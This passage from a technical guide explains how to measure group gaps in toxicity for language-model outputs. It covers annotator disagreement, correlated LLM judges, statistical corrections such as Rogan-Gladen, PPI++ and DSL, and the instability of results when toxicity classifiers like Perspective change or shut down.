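Some disagreement is still error. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) notes that annotators also misread texts, and describes asking them to explain their labels as a way to tell misreadings from real differences in opinion.

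Schouten and colleagues tried to separate mistakes from differences in perspective by reviewing 47 English comments with their annotators. Depending on the question, the annotators had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments. Agreement rose to at least 72% for every question after they corrected mistakes and accepted differing answers that were both right. Most of the remaining disagreements were differences in perspective. These results suggest that annotators disagree partly because of mistakes and partly because they see comments differently, but the evidence is limited because the annotators judged their own disagreements and had already agreed that all 47 comments were toxic.

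How a bias audit should settle disagreements among readers depends on what the reference label is supposed to represent. Suppose all readers call 2% of the outputs about each group toxic, and one reader in three also objects to another 9% of the outputs about group B. The gap between the groups is zero by majority vote but 3 points by the average share of readers who object, because group B's figure rises from 2% to 5%. Both numbers are correct, but an audit that reports only the first would hide a real difference in how readers respond to the two sets of outputs.

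How much error noisy labels cause also depends on the reference. Chew and Williams used about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia talk pages to estimate how personal attacks relate to whether the writer was logged in. They corrected an automated classifier with the majority label of two crowd workers, breaking ties at random. When the reference was the majority view of a separate panel, the estimate was off by 0.42 from a true value of −1.50. When the reference was the average share of the panel that saw an attack, the estimate was off by 0.02 from a true value of −1.10. Two people drawn from a crowd give a fair estimate of its average opinion but an unreliable estimate of its majority view.

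Auditors should therefore correct misreadings, keep differences in opinion, and report the gap under both the majority label and the average share.

### Majority vote and adjudication

If an audit needs a single label per text, a majority vote is the simplest way to get one. It removes mistakes that annotators make independently, but it keeps any mistake that most of them share. Chew and Williams simulated 50,000 items, some of which were difficult for every coder. Corrections that relied on the coders' majority label came within a percentage point of the true prevalence on average. But they badly underestimated how much the label varied with a characteristic of the items, and the 95% confidence intervals for that relationship never contained the true value. A gap between groups is a relationship of this kind, so a plausible overall rate isn't evidence that the gap is right.

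Many research teams ask an expert to decide only the disputed items. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a version of this method in which two people worked independently and then discussed their differences, and a third person settled any remaining disagreements. The process is thorough but slow, and labelling 72 annotation tasks this way cost them about 6,300 euros in staff time.

If an expert reviews only the outputs that annotators disagree on, mistakes the annotators share go uncorrected. Suppose two annotators read 1,500 outputs about each of two groups, and 30 in each set are truly toxic. The annotators both label 20 of those toxic and disagree on 40 outputs in each set, including the other 10 toxic ones. They also both misread the same dialect expression and label the same 15 harmless outputs about group B toxic. Even if the expert settles every dispute correctly, 30 outputs about group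 A and 45 about group B are labeled toxic, a false gap of one percentage point. Adding a third annotator who misreads the expression the same way would not remove the gap.

An expert can catch this kind of mistake by reading a random sample of all items, including those without disagreement. If the expert reads 20% of the outputs about group B, the sample will include about 3 of the 15 misread texts, and each counts as five when estimating the total. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and the expert spends most of the time reading obviously harmless texts.

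A mixture of the two works better. For group B, the expert could read all 40 disputed texts, all 35 that both annotators call toxic, and a random tenth of the 1,425 that both call harmless, to look for hostility they both missed. The expert would read about 218 texts instead of 300 and catch all 15 shared mistakes.

Chew and Williams also recommend giving disputed items a high chance of adjudication and agreed items a lower chance that is never zero. In their simulations, disputed items were eleven times as likely as agreed items to go to the adjudicator. They suggest having people label 10% to 20% of all items and an adjudicator decide 10% to 25% of those. They also provide an estimator that combines the two kinds of label. But about 43% of their simulated items were positive. When only 2% of outputs are toxic, an auditor should probably review a larger share of the texts that annotators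 call toxic than Chew and Williams suggest.

Adjudication can't correct a mistake that the adjudicator also makes, as Chew and Williams acknowledge. An audit that compares dialects therefore needs adjudicators who speak those dialects. It also helps if adjudicators decide before they see the annotators' votes, and record whether each label they changed was a misreading or a matter of opinion.

### Language-model judges that agree

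Some auditors replace the human panel with several language models and trust the labels on which they agree. This works less well than the number of judges suggests, because the models make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had five small open models, each with two different prompts, choose the better of two answers. The average correlation between any two judges' errors was 0.21. The number of independent judges that would carry the same statistical information is

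effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

For ten judges with this correlation, the result is about 3.5.

Stronger models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing strong models from different companies did not help much, because their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

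Adding judges that make independent errors helps only if those judges are also accurate. The errors of strong and weak models were barely correlated (0.07), so adding five weak judges to six strong ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

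Shared errors also make results look too certain. Hossain and colleagues resampled comparisons between two sets of answers. In up to 28% of them, one set was significantly better when they counted every vote as separate evidence, but not when they counted each pair of answers once. A bias audit that pools ten judges' votes on each output would have the same problem.

These figures come from choices between two answers, so the correlations for toxicity labels could be higher or lower. On a dataset about safety, the three strong models were right only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. If several judges all over-flag the same dialect, they will agree on the false positives, and their agreement will make the labels look reliable. People should therefore read a random sample of the outputs on which the judges are unanimous.

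### A check on 120 responses

A validation from November 2026 shows how much an auditor can learn from a small sample. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), Alam asked two language models to choose between social groups, for example by saying whether men or women are more trustworthy. A rule-based labeller marked a response "unfair" if the model chose a group and "fair" if it declined. Alam then labelled 120 responses without seeing the rule's labels. The sample covered all 26 experimental conditions, including some with internal model components switched off.

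| | Alam: unfair | Alam: fair | Alam: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: unfair | 83 | 3 | 0 |
| Rule: fair | 4 | 18 | 1 |
| Rule: unclear | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The rule agreed with Alam's blind labels on 104 of the 120 responses, or 87%. In an earlier check, where the annotator could see the rule's labels, agreement was 95%, even though Alam had not yet improved the rule. The two samples differ, so the visible labels may explain only part of the drop, but the blind figure is more trustworthy.

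The rule misclassified 3 of the 25 fair responses as unfair, a rate of 12% (95% confidence interval 4% to 30%). Estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 160 fair responses. The sample also has fewer than five responses per condition, which is too few to estimate a separate error rate for each.

A more serious problem is that the rule uses only the first 250 characters of a response. It agreed with Alam on 91% of the responses that fit within that limit, but on only 70% of the longer ones. Switching off components made responses longer, so the rule made more mistakes in some of the conditions that Alam wanted to compare. In a bias audit, such a rule would likewise make more mistakes on one group if a model wrote longer answers about that group.

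Alam was the only annotator, so agreement between readers could not be measured. A second rule-based labeller supported the main results, but Alam points out that it uses the same list of refusal phrases and the same test of a response's opening words, so it misses the same cases.

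## Correcting the measured gap with human labels

When people have labelled a sample of the outputs about each group, an auditor can use those labels to correct the rates at which the automated labeller flags outputs. The best-known correction calculates each group's true rate from its flagged rate and the automated labeller's error rates. It is exact if the auditor knows the error rates for each group, but it can widen a false gap if the auditor applies the same error rates to every group. Newer methods avoid this by comparing human and automated labels within each group.

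### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence in the earlier formula for a flagged rate gives

flagged rate = false-positive rate + prevalence × J

where J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. In the earlier example of two groups with equal toxicity, the labeller catches 80% of toxic text about both groups but wrongly flags 1% of harmless text about group A and 4% about group B. The corrected rate for group A is (2.58 − 1) / 0.79, or 2%. For group B it is (5.52 − 4) / 0.76, also 2%, so the false gap disappears.

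In practice, auditors have to estimate the error rates, and small mistakes matter when toxic text is rare. If the estimated false-positive rate for group A were 0.5 percentage points too high, the corrected rate would be about 0.6 points too low. If the estimate were 3% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be −0.5%, which is impossible.

### Pooled error rates widen a false gap

Many auditors check a labeller on one sample that mixes all the groups, and so get a single false-positive rate for all of them. In the example, that rate would be 2.5% and J would be 0.775.

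| | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 2.58% | 5.52% | 2.9 |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0 |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 0.1% | 3.9% | 3.8 |

The pooled correction subtracts 2.5 points from both groups' flagged rates, which leaves the gap unchanged, and then divides by 0.775, which widens it. The ratio between the groups rises from 2.1 to about 38. The corrected result is less accurate than the uncorrected one, but an auditor would probably trust it more.

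Dividing the measured gap by J recovers the real gap when the classifier's error rates are the same for every group. When the rates differ, part of the measured gap comes from that difference, and dividing by a pooled J enlarges that part too.

In Yue and Vance's study of news comments, the textbook correction increased the false rise in toxicity under Claude Haiku's labels from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level of reply. They then simulated the correction with 2,000 randomly drawn human labels for many combinations of labeller, dataset and statistic. In 56% of the 441 combinations where they could calculate it, the correction moved the result further from the human-labelled value. In at least half of all the combinations, the corrected 95% intervals almost never contained that value.

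### How precise is a corrected rate?

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty of a Rogan-Gladen estimate. Let r be the flagged rate among n scored outputs, p the prevalence, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. If people have labelled m₀ harmless and m₁ toxic outputs, then

variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × t(1 − t)/m₁] / J²

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on each side. For small samples, Lee and colleagues calculate each error rate as if its sample contained one more success and one more failure. In simulations with 1,000 scored items and 200 human-labelled ones, the adjusted intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. When two groups have separate human-labelled samples, the auditor adds their variances to get the variance of the gap between them.

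Scoring more outputs reduces only the r(1 − r)/n term. The other two terms depend on the number of human labels. Dividing by J² inflates all three terms when the automated labeller is weak.

Lee and colleagues therefore ask when the correction is more precise than reporting the share of human-labelled outputs that are toxic. If the labeller has unlimited outputs to score and errs equally often on toxic and harmless text, J must be above about 0.71 even at a prevalence of 50%, where the correction helps most. At a prevalence of 2%, J must be above 0.96. None of the seven language-model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's choices between chatbot answers, met this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

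In a toxicity audit, a Rogan-Gladen estimate will therefore usually be less precise than an estimate made directly from the same human labels. The Rogan-Gladen method uses the labels only to estimate the automated labeller's error rates, and doesn't use the proportion of text in a random sample that people labelled toxic.

### Borrowing error rates from another model or group

The Rogan-Gladen correction still has the advantage that the human-labelled texts can differ in prevalence from the texts under audit, as long as the automated labeller's error rates are the same on both. Lee and colleagues simulated a true rate of 50% in the scored data and between 25% and 75% in the human-labelled data. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased across that range. An auditor could therefore measure the error rates once and reuse them on other texts, provided the rates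 are the same there.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when a judge's error rates differ between models. In one simulation, two models differed in accuracy by five points, and the correction used the same error rates for both. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected difference was further from the truth than the uncorrected one, and its intervals contained the truth less often.

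Fiedler also tested the correction on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Mistral Large judged whether the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, led to the right answer. The table includes PPI++, a method explained below.

| Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in points (95% interval) | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
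| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

In biology, the judge's labels already favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ favoured the right model with half as many human labels per model, but it overestimated the difference. This may be because Gemma did unusually well on the human-labelled questions, which PPI++ mostly relies on when the judge is this weak.

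Fiedler proposes two diagnostics, J for each model and the difference between the two values, each reported with a confidence interval. In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, which was a clear warning. In maths, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for the difference just included zero, yet the shared correction gave a confidently wrong result. Fiedler therefore treats the diagnostics as warnings and does not accept a correction just because it passes them.

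The same reasoning applies to social groups, because using one set of error rates for two groups is the same mistake as sharing them between two models. Fiedler's bias formula, rewritten for groups, gives the error from correcting group B's flagged rate with group A's error rates:

error = {p(B) × [t(B) − t(A)] + [1 − p(B)] × [f(B) − f(A)]} / J(A)

In the example this is 0.98 × 3 / 0.79, or 3.7 points. Yet J is 0.79 for group A and 0.76 for group B, so both diagnostics look reassuring. They suited Fiedler's simulation better because the judge there made both kinds of error equally often. In an audit where most outputs are harmless, false-positive rates matter far more than false-negative rates. Auditors should report J for each group, but before pooling anything they should check the difference in false-positive rates, with its interval.

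Fiedler's method of calculating intervals can also be used in bias audits. It randomly resamples the questions thousands of times, keeping both models' answers to each question together. An auditor who uses the same prompts for every group should likewise resample whole prompts, with all their completions.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. It needs no error rates. Instead, it measures how far the flagged rate is from the human rate in a random sample of one group's outputs and shifts that group's overall flagged rate by the same amount:

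PPI estimate = flagged rate among all outputs + (human rate in the sample − flagged rate in the sample)

Here "human rate" means the share that people call toxic. The estimated gap is group B's estimate minus group A's.

Suppose people read 1,500 randomly drawn outputs out of 10,000 about each group, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic according to people | 27 (1.8%) | 36 (2.4%) |
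| Flagged by the labeller | 36 (2.4%) | 93 (6.2%) |
| Both toxic and flagged | 22 | 29 |
| Flagged among all 10,000 outputs | 2.58% | 5.52% |

PPI gives 2.58 + (1.8 − 2.4), or 1.98%, for group A and 5.52 + (2.4 − 6.2), or 1.72%, for group B. The estimated gap (B minus A) is −0.26 percentage points.

An auditor must calculate the shift separately for each group. In this sample, a pooled shift would subtract 2.2 points from both flagged rates and leave the false gap at 2.94 points.

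PPI++ is a later version that gives the automated labels only as much weight as they deserve:

PPI++ estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate among all outputs − flagged rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the human labels alone. In group B, the labeller flagged 6.2% of the sample but only 5.52% of all outputs. The sample therefore probably contains slightly too much toxic text, and PPI++ lowers the human rate a little. The most precise value of λ is approximately p(1 − p)J / [r(1 − r)], which auditors can estimate from the sample. Here it is 0.61 for group A and 0.31 for group B. The gap is

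gap = human rate(B) − human rate(A) + λ(B) × shift(B) − λ(A) × shift(A)

where each shift is the flagged rate among all the group's outputs minus the flagged rate in its sample.

When every label is either "toxic" or "harmless", PPI++ with these values of λ gives the same answer as a weighted average, which is easier to explain. For group B, people labeled 29 of the 93 flagged outputs they read as toxic, and 7 of the 1,407 unflagged ones. Weighting those two rates by the shares of all group B outputs that were flagged (5.52%) and unflagged (94.48%) gives 5.52% × 29/93 + 94.48% × 7/1,407, or 2.19%.

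The 95% margin for one group is

1.96 × √[(1 − share of outputs read) × variance of (human label − λ × flag) / number read]

where the label and the flag are each 1 or 0. The margin for the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. These are the results for the sample above:

| Method | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.80% | 2.40% | 0.60 | −0.3 to 1.5 |
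| Rogan-Gladen, each group's own error rates | 2.02% | 1.51% | −0.52 | −1.9 to 0.9 |
| PPI | 1.98% | 1.72% | −0.26 | −1.4 to 0.9 |
| PPI++ | 1.91% | 2.19% | 0.28 | −0.5 to 1.0 |

The intervals are for the gap among the 10,000 outputs per group that the auditor collected. All four contain the true gap of zero and exclude the 2.94-point gap in flagged rates. PPI++ gives the narrowest interval. People would have to read about 50% more outputs to get an interval that narrow from human labels alone. Ordinary PPI and Rogan-Gladen both give wider intervals than the human labels alone.

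A poor labeller doesn't bias PPI or PPI++, but it reduces what the human labels are worth. With PPI++ and many scored outputs, each human label is worth about 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels without a labeller, where

ρ² = J² × p(1 − p) / [r(1 − r)]

is the squared correlation between human labels and flags. In the example, ρ² is 0.49 for group A and 0.22 for group B, so each human label is worth about 1.9 labels for group A and 1.3 for group B. If the labeller flagged texts at random, ρ² would be zero and PPI++ would fall back on the human labels.

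These calculations assume a reasonably large sample. Yue and Vance simulated audits with as few as 250 human labels and found that, for some statistics, the share of 95% intervals from PPI++ that contained the true value was as low as 55%. This was partly because small random samples often missed the few comments that most influenced the result. If 2% of outputs are toxic, a random sample of 250 would include only about five toxic ones, so an audit of rare toxicity could have a similar problem.

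### Samples that over-represent some outputs

If people have read more of the high-scoring outputs, an auditor can use design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023. It begins with a prediction g, between 0 and 1, of how likely people are to call an output toxic. The auditor can fit a model that predicts the human label from the labeller's score and the group. DSL then replaces each output's label with a corrected value:

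- If nobody read the output, the value is g.
- If people read it, the value is g + (human label − g) / π, where π is the probability with which the auditor selected it.

The average of these values over a group's outputs estimates the group's rate, and the difference between two groups' averages estimates the gap. The standard error of each average is the standard deviation of the values divided by the square root of the number of outputs.

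Individual values can fall well outside the range from 0 to 1. If an output has a prediction of 0.1 and a 10% chance of being read, its value is 9.1 if people read it and call it toxic, −0.9 if they call it harmless, and 0.1 if nobody reads it. But the average over all possible samples is exactly 1 if the output is toxic (0.1 × 9.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) and exactly 0 if it is harmless (0.1 × (−0.9) + 0.9 × 0.1).

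This correction works for any prediction, because the errors in g cancel. Yue and Vance proved that their variant stays unbiased for statistics such as a gap in rates, even if an adversary who knows the human labels chooses the labeller's outputs to mislead the audit. A bad prediction only makes the corrected values more variable and the interval wider.

The cancellation depends on using the right value of π. In the stratified sample described earlier, people read every flagged output and a random selection of the others, 1,500 per group in total. If an auditor applied the PPI formula as though this were a simple random sample, the estimated toxicity rates would be −3.6% for group A and −20.3% for group B. With the right probabilities, both estimates are close to 2%. Every output also needs a nonzero chance of being read, because otherwise nothing would correct its prediction.

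### When an expert has reviewed only some of the labels

PPI and DSL treat the human labels as correct. If annotators wrongly call harmless text about group B toxic, the methods reproduce that gap. In many audits, two annotators label the whole sample and an expert then decides only some of the items. Chew and Williams developed partially adjudicated DSL (PA-DSL) for this case. It makes four assumptions:

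- The auditor chose the outputs to be read at random, with known probabilities.
- The auditor also chose which of them the expert reviewed at random, with known probabilities. These may depend on whether the annotators disagreed, but they can't be zero.
- The expert's decision is the correct label by definition.
- The annotators may make any mistakes at all, including shared ones.

PA-DSL applies the DSL correction twice:

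1. Fit a model to the reviewed outputs that predicts the expert's decision from the labeller's score, the group and the annotators' labels. Call its prediction μ.
2. Give every output that the annotators read a provisional label. For outputs the expert did not review, this is μ. For the others, it is μ + (expert's label − μ) / ρ, where ρ is the probability that the expert would review the output.
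3. Fit another model that predicts the provisional label from the score and the group alone. Call its prediction g.
4. Give every output a final value. For outputs nobody read, this is g. For the others, it is g + (provisional label − g) / π.
5. Average the final values within each group and subtract one average from the other.

Chew and Williams divide the data into five parts so that the models never make predictions for outputs they were fitted to.

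Suppose annotators have a 10% chance of reading a toxic output. If they read it, they disagree about it, which gives it a 50% chance of expert review. With μ = 0.6 and g = 0.1, its final value is 13.1 if the expert reviews it (5% probability), 5.1 if only the annotators read it (5%), and 0.1 if nobody does (90%). The average value is again exactly 1.

PA-DSL uses the annotators' labels to predict what the expert would have decided, so it gains precision when those labels are informative. Applying ordinary DSL to the expert's labels alone would be simpler and also unbiased, but it would discard most of the human labels.

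Chew and Williams tested PA-DSL on the Wikipedia Detox comments described earlier, again measuring how personal attacks relate to whether the writer was logged in. This time the reference labels came from a statistical model of the separate panel's votes, giving a true coefficient of −1.42. In each of 200 trials, they drew about 10% of the comments for annotation and about a quarter of those for review.

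| Method | Average error | Typical error (root mean square) | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier scores only | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0% |
| DSL with two annotators' majority label | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0% |
| DSL with reviewed labels only | 0.005 | 0.098 | 93.5% |
| PA-DSL | 0.009 | 0.083 | 97.5% |

Correcting the classifier with unreviewed labels removed very little of the error. PA-DSL's typical error was about 15% lower than that of DSL with reviewed labels only. Chew and Williams report a reduction of 10% to 17% across their main tests when the annotators' labels were informative. When the annotators were unreliable and the expert reviewed only 10% of their items, PA-DSL offered almost no improvement. Results were similar when Chew and Williams estimated a simple prevalence, which is closer to what a bias audit needs.

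PA-DSL probably needs more care when toxic text is rare. Suppose two annotators read 15% of a group's 10,000 outputs, and the expert reviews a tenth of those that both call harmless. If the expert finds one toxic text, it counts as about 67 outputs and adds roughly 0.7 percentage points to the group's estimated toxicity rate. The estimate would be steadier if the expert reviewed more of the outputs that both annotators call harmless.

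### Maximum-likelihood methods

TeBlunthuis and colleagues correct for classification errors with maximum-likelihood adjustment. In a bias audit, the method models how the chance of toxic text depends on the group, and how the chance of a flag depends on both the true label and the group. It then finds the values of these chances that make the observed human labels and flags most probable. Outputs without human labels still help estimate these values, because the chance that such an output is flagged is p × t + (1 − p) × f, where, for its group, p is the chance that an output is toxic, t is the chance that a toxic output is flagged, and f is the chance that a non-toxic output is flagged.

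In a bias audit, toxicity is the outcome, and the labelling errors may depend on the group. Of the four correction methods that TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared in simulations, only maximum-likelihood adjustment handled this case. If group is the only predictor, it gives the same estimates for the worked example as PPI++, 1.91% and 2.19%. It is more useful when an auditor also wants to account for another variable, such as the prompt's topic. But the auditor must describe the labeller's errors correctly. Assuming equal error rates across groups would bring back the problem with pooled correction.

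*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) adds limits to this approach for audits with few human labels. It uses the labels to calculate a plausible range for each error rate, by default a 75% credible interval, and keeps each estimate within that range. For group B in the worked example, the false-positive rate would have to stay between about 3.8% and 5.1%.

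These limits make the estimate less variable but can bias it if the true error rate lies outside them. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe model outputs, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, about as much as adding 10% more human labels would. A version with separate limits for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. Shen and colleagues estimated overall failure rates, not gaps between groups, so the benefit for a bias audit is less certain. Auditors who use the method should calculate the limits separately for each group. When failures are rare, a wrong limit on the false-positive rate harms the estimate most.

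### Which correction to use

| What the auditor has | Suitable method | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of human labels for each group | PPI++ in each group | The sample is random within each group |
| A sample that over-represents some outputs | DSL | The recorded selection probabilities are right, and none is zero |
| Annotators' labels, with expert review of some | PA-DSL | The expert is right, and every output read had a chance of review |
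| Human labels for each group and other variables to account for | Maximum-likelihood adjustment | The description of the labeller's errors is right and includes the group |
| Only a few human labels for each group | Constrained maximum likelihood | The limits contain the labeller's true error rates |
| Error rates for each group, measured on another model's outputs | Rogan-Gladen | The error rates are the same on the new outputs, and J is high |
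| One set of error rates for all groups | No correction | Nothing shows whether the errors differ between groups |

For most bias audits, PPI++ or DSL is the best choice, because neither depends on assumptions about the labeller's errors. An auditor who also wants to publish the labeller's error rates for each group can estimate them more precisely with Gao and Gronsbell's method, which also uses the outputs without human labels.

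Sometimes it is better to estimate the gap from the human labels alone. If people can label every output, no correction is needed. If the human-only interval is already narrow enough to answer the audit's question, a correction adds complexity for little benefit. The same is true when ρ² is close to zero. For an automated labeller with group B's error rates, ρ² would be only about 0.015 at a prevalence of 0.1%, so using its labels would help about as much as collecting 1.5% more human labels.

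Even then, the auditor can use the scores to draw a stratified sample for people to read. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,500 outputs would contain only one or two toxic texts, too few to compare groups.

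## Keeping results comparable when the classifier changes

A corrected gap depends mainly on human labels, but most published gaps are uncorrected and depend on the classifier version the auditor used. When the classifier changes, the gap can change even if the audited model stays the same. Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective without notice, and its closure on 31 December 2026 forces everyone who relied on it to change labellers at the same time.

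### The same texts, scored again

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored old texts with Perspective in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In RealToxicityPrompts, 21,744 prompts scored above 0.5 when Gehman and colleagues released the dataset in 2020, but only 11,676 did in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues report a net drop of 49%, although their counts give 46%.

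Models' results fell too. GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts dropped from 0.75 to 0.62 on the same continuations, according to Pozzobon's own summary of the study. Anyone who compared a new model's 2023 result with GPT-3's published one would have credited the new model with a 0.13 improvement that came from changes to Perspective.

HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, adds new models over time and keeps the old results. In its toxicity test, each model continues each of 1,000 prompts five times. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations of all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of toxic continuations changed for only 13 models, but 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0% and moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, stayed at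 10.1% but dropped three places because other models' rates had fallen.

The drift also varied between methods. UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% at publication and 23.6% a few months later. Yet it looked worse against competing methods than it had before, while an older method, DAPT, looked better. This means no single conversion factor could have corrected both results.

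### Why a gap between groups moves too

In the earlier example, 2% of outputs about each group are toxic and the labeller flags 80% of them. Suppose an update halves the false-positive rate for group B and changes nothing else.

| | Flagged rate, A | Flagged rate, B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update (false-positive rates 1% and 4%) | 2.58% | 5.52% | 2.94 |
| After the update (false-positive rates 1% and 2%) | 2.58% | 3.56% | 0.98 |

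An auditor who tested last year's model with the old version of the classifier and this year's with the new one would report that the gap had shrunk by two thirds, even though the true gap is zero in both years.

Updates are likely to affect groups differently, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective partly to stop it from flagging harmless mentions of particular groups. Even an update that lowered every score by the same amount could change the gap between two groups' toxicity rates. With a threshold of 0.5, if 3% of the outputs about group B but only 0.5% of those about group A scored between 0.5 and 0.6, lowering all scores by 0.1 would narrow the gap by 2.5 percentage points.

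An update can also arrive in the middle of an audit. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), which tests five commercial moderation services, lists a limit of one text per second for Perspective. At that speed, scoring 2.5 million completions takes 29 days. If the auditor scores all the completions about group A first, an update in the third week affects only group B. Scoring the completions in random order keeps the update from affecting only one group.

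Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed control set and rescore it whenever they add a model, to detect silent updates to the classifier. If an update changes 1% of labels, a control set of 300 texts has a 95% chance of including at least one changed label. Comparing scores is more sensitive than comparing labels. A language-model judge's scores may vary from run to run, so the auditor should first score the control set twice on one day to measure normal variation.

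### When the same classifier filters and grades

Developers have used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, and researchers have then used it to grade the resulting models. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation. The same classifier errors affect both what the model learns and how it is graded.

False positives can remove too much harmless text from the training data. Welbl and colleagues found that toxicity scores don't reveal the resulting loss of quality on African American English and on text about minority groups. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar loss, using both human and automatic ratings of quality.

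Toxic text that the classifier misses is just as hard to detect. Suppose 2% of a model's outputs about each group are toxic, and the classifier catches 80% of the toxic outputs about group A but only 50% of those about group B. If the developer blocks every output the classifier flags, about 0.4% of the remaining outputs about group A and 1.0% of those about group B will be toxic. An auditor who grades the remaining outputs with the same classifier and threshold will find a rate of zero for both groups, although the true rate is 2.5 times as high for group B as for group A.

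In HELM, Cohere's models took most of the top places for low toxicity. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Cohere had described a pipeline related to filtering with Perspective. If a similar filter shaped the training data, Perspective's scores are weak evidence that the models produce very little toxic text, though this may well be true, as human readers confirmed for DeepMind's filtered model.

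An auditor should ask the developer which classifiers it used for filtering, training and screening, and choose a different labeller for the audit. If the developer used Perspective, switching to Detoxify only partly avoids the overlap, because Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw, which develops Perspective. Having people label a random sample of outputs avoids measuring toxicity with a classifier that shaped the model. The auditor still needs a separate test to detect any loss of quality in how the model handles harmless text about each group.

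### What Perspective leaves behind

Perspective API closes at the end of 2026, so from January 2027 nobody will be able to run RealToxicityPrompts or PolygloToxicityPrompts on a new model as their creators did. The prompts will still work with another classifier, but the results won't be comparable with the published ones. Jigsaw stopped considering requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026, so only existing users can still score stored outputs before the closure. Those on the standard quota who haven't started by early December will only have time to score a random sample of any very large set.

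Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, including Civil Comments and RealToxicityPrompts. They collected the scores between 22 May and 28 August 2026. About 4% of the texts have no score, mostly because Perspective does not support their language. Each record contains six scores, including those for toxicity, insult and threat, along with an identifier and the time of the query. Users have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be on the platforms that hosted them.

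Perspective has no public version number, so the query time is the closest substitute. If Jigsaw retrained the model that summer, the archive contains scores from more than one version.

Hartmann and colleagues recommend the archive only as a fixed reference for historical comparison. An auditor can run a new labeller on the archived texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. For datasets with human labels, such as Civil Comments, researchers can also keep studying Perspective's errors on text about each group after the service closes. The archive can't provide scores for a new model's outputs or recover scores from earlier versions of Perspective. Training a new classifier on the archived scores would preserve Perspective's errors.

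### Comparing the replacements

Switching to another tool can change results more than updating the current one. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity among fans of romance video games, compares several labellers on the same human-labelled posts. The table shows the results for posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. The last column is calculated from the other two.

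| Labeller | Precision | True-positive rate | Posts flagged for every 100 that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 37% | 58% | 157 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 41% | 12% | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge | 84% | 80% | 95 |

Replacing Perspective with OpenAI's service would reduce measured toxicity by about four fifths on identical posts. The study doesn't compare errors between social groups, so DeepSeek's better figures don't show that it would correctly measure a gap between those groups.

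The main replacements differ in ways that matter to a bias audit:

| Replacement | Can the auditor fix the version? | Definition | Known group errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Yes, by saving the model file | Jigsaw's | Higher scores for African American English |
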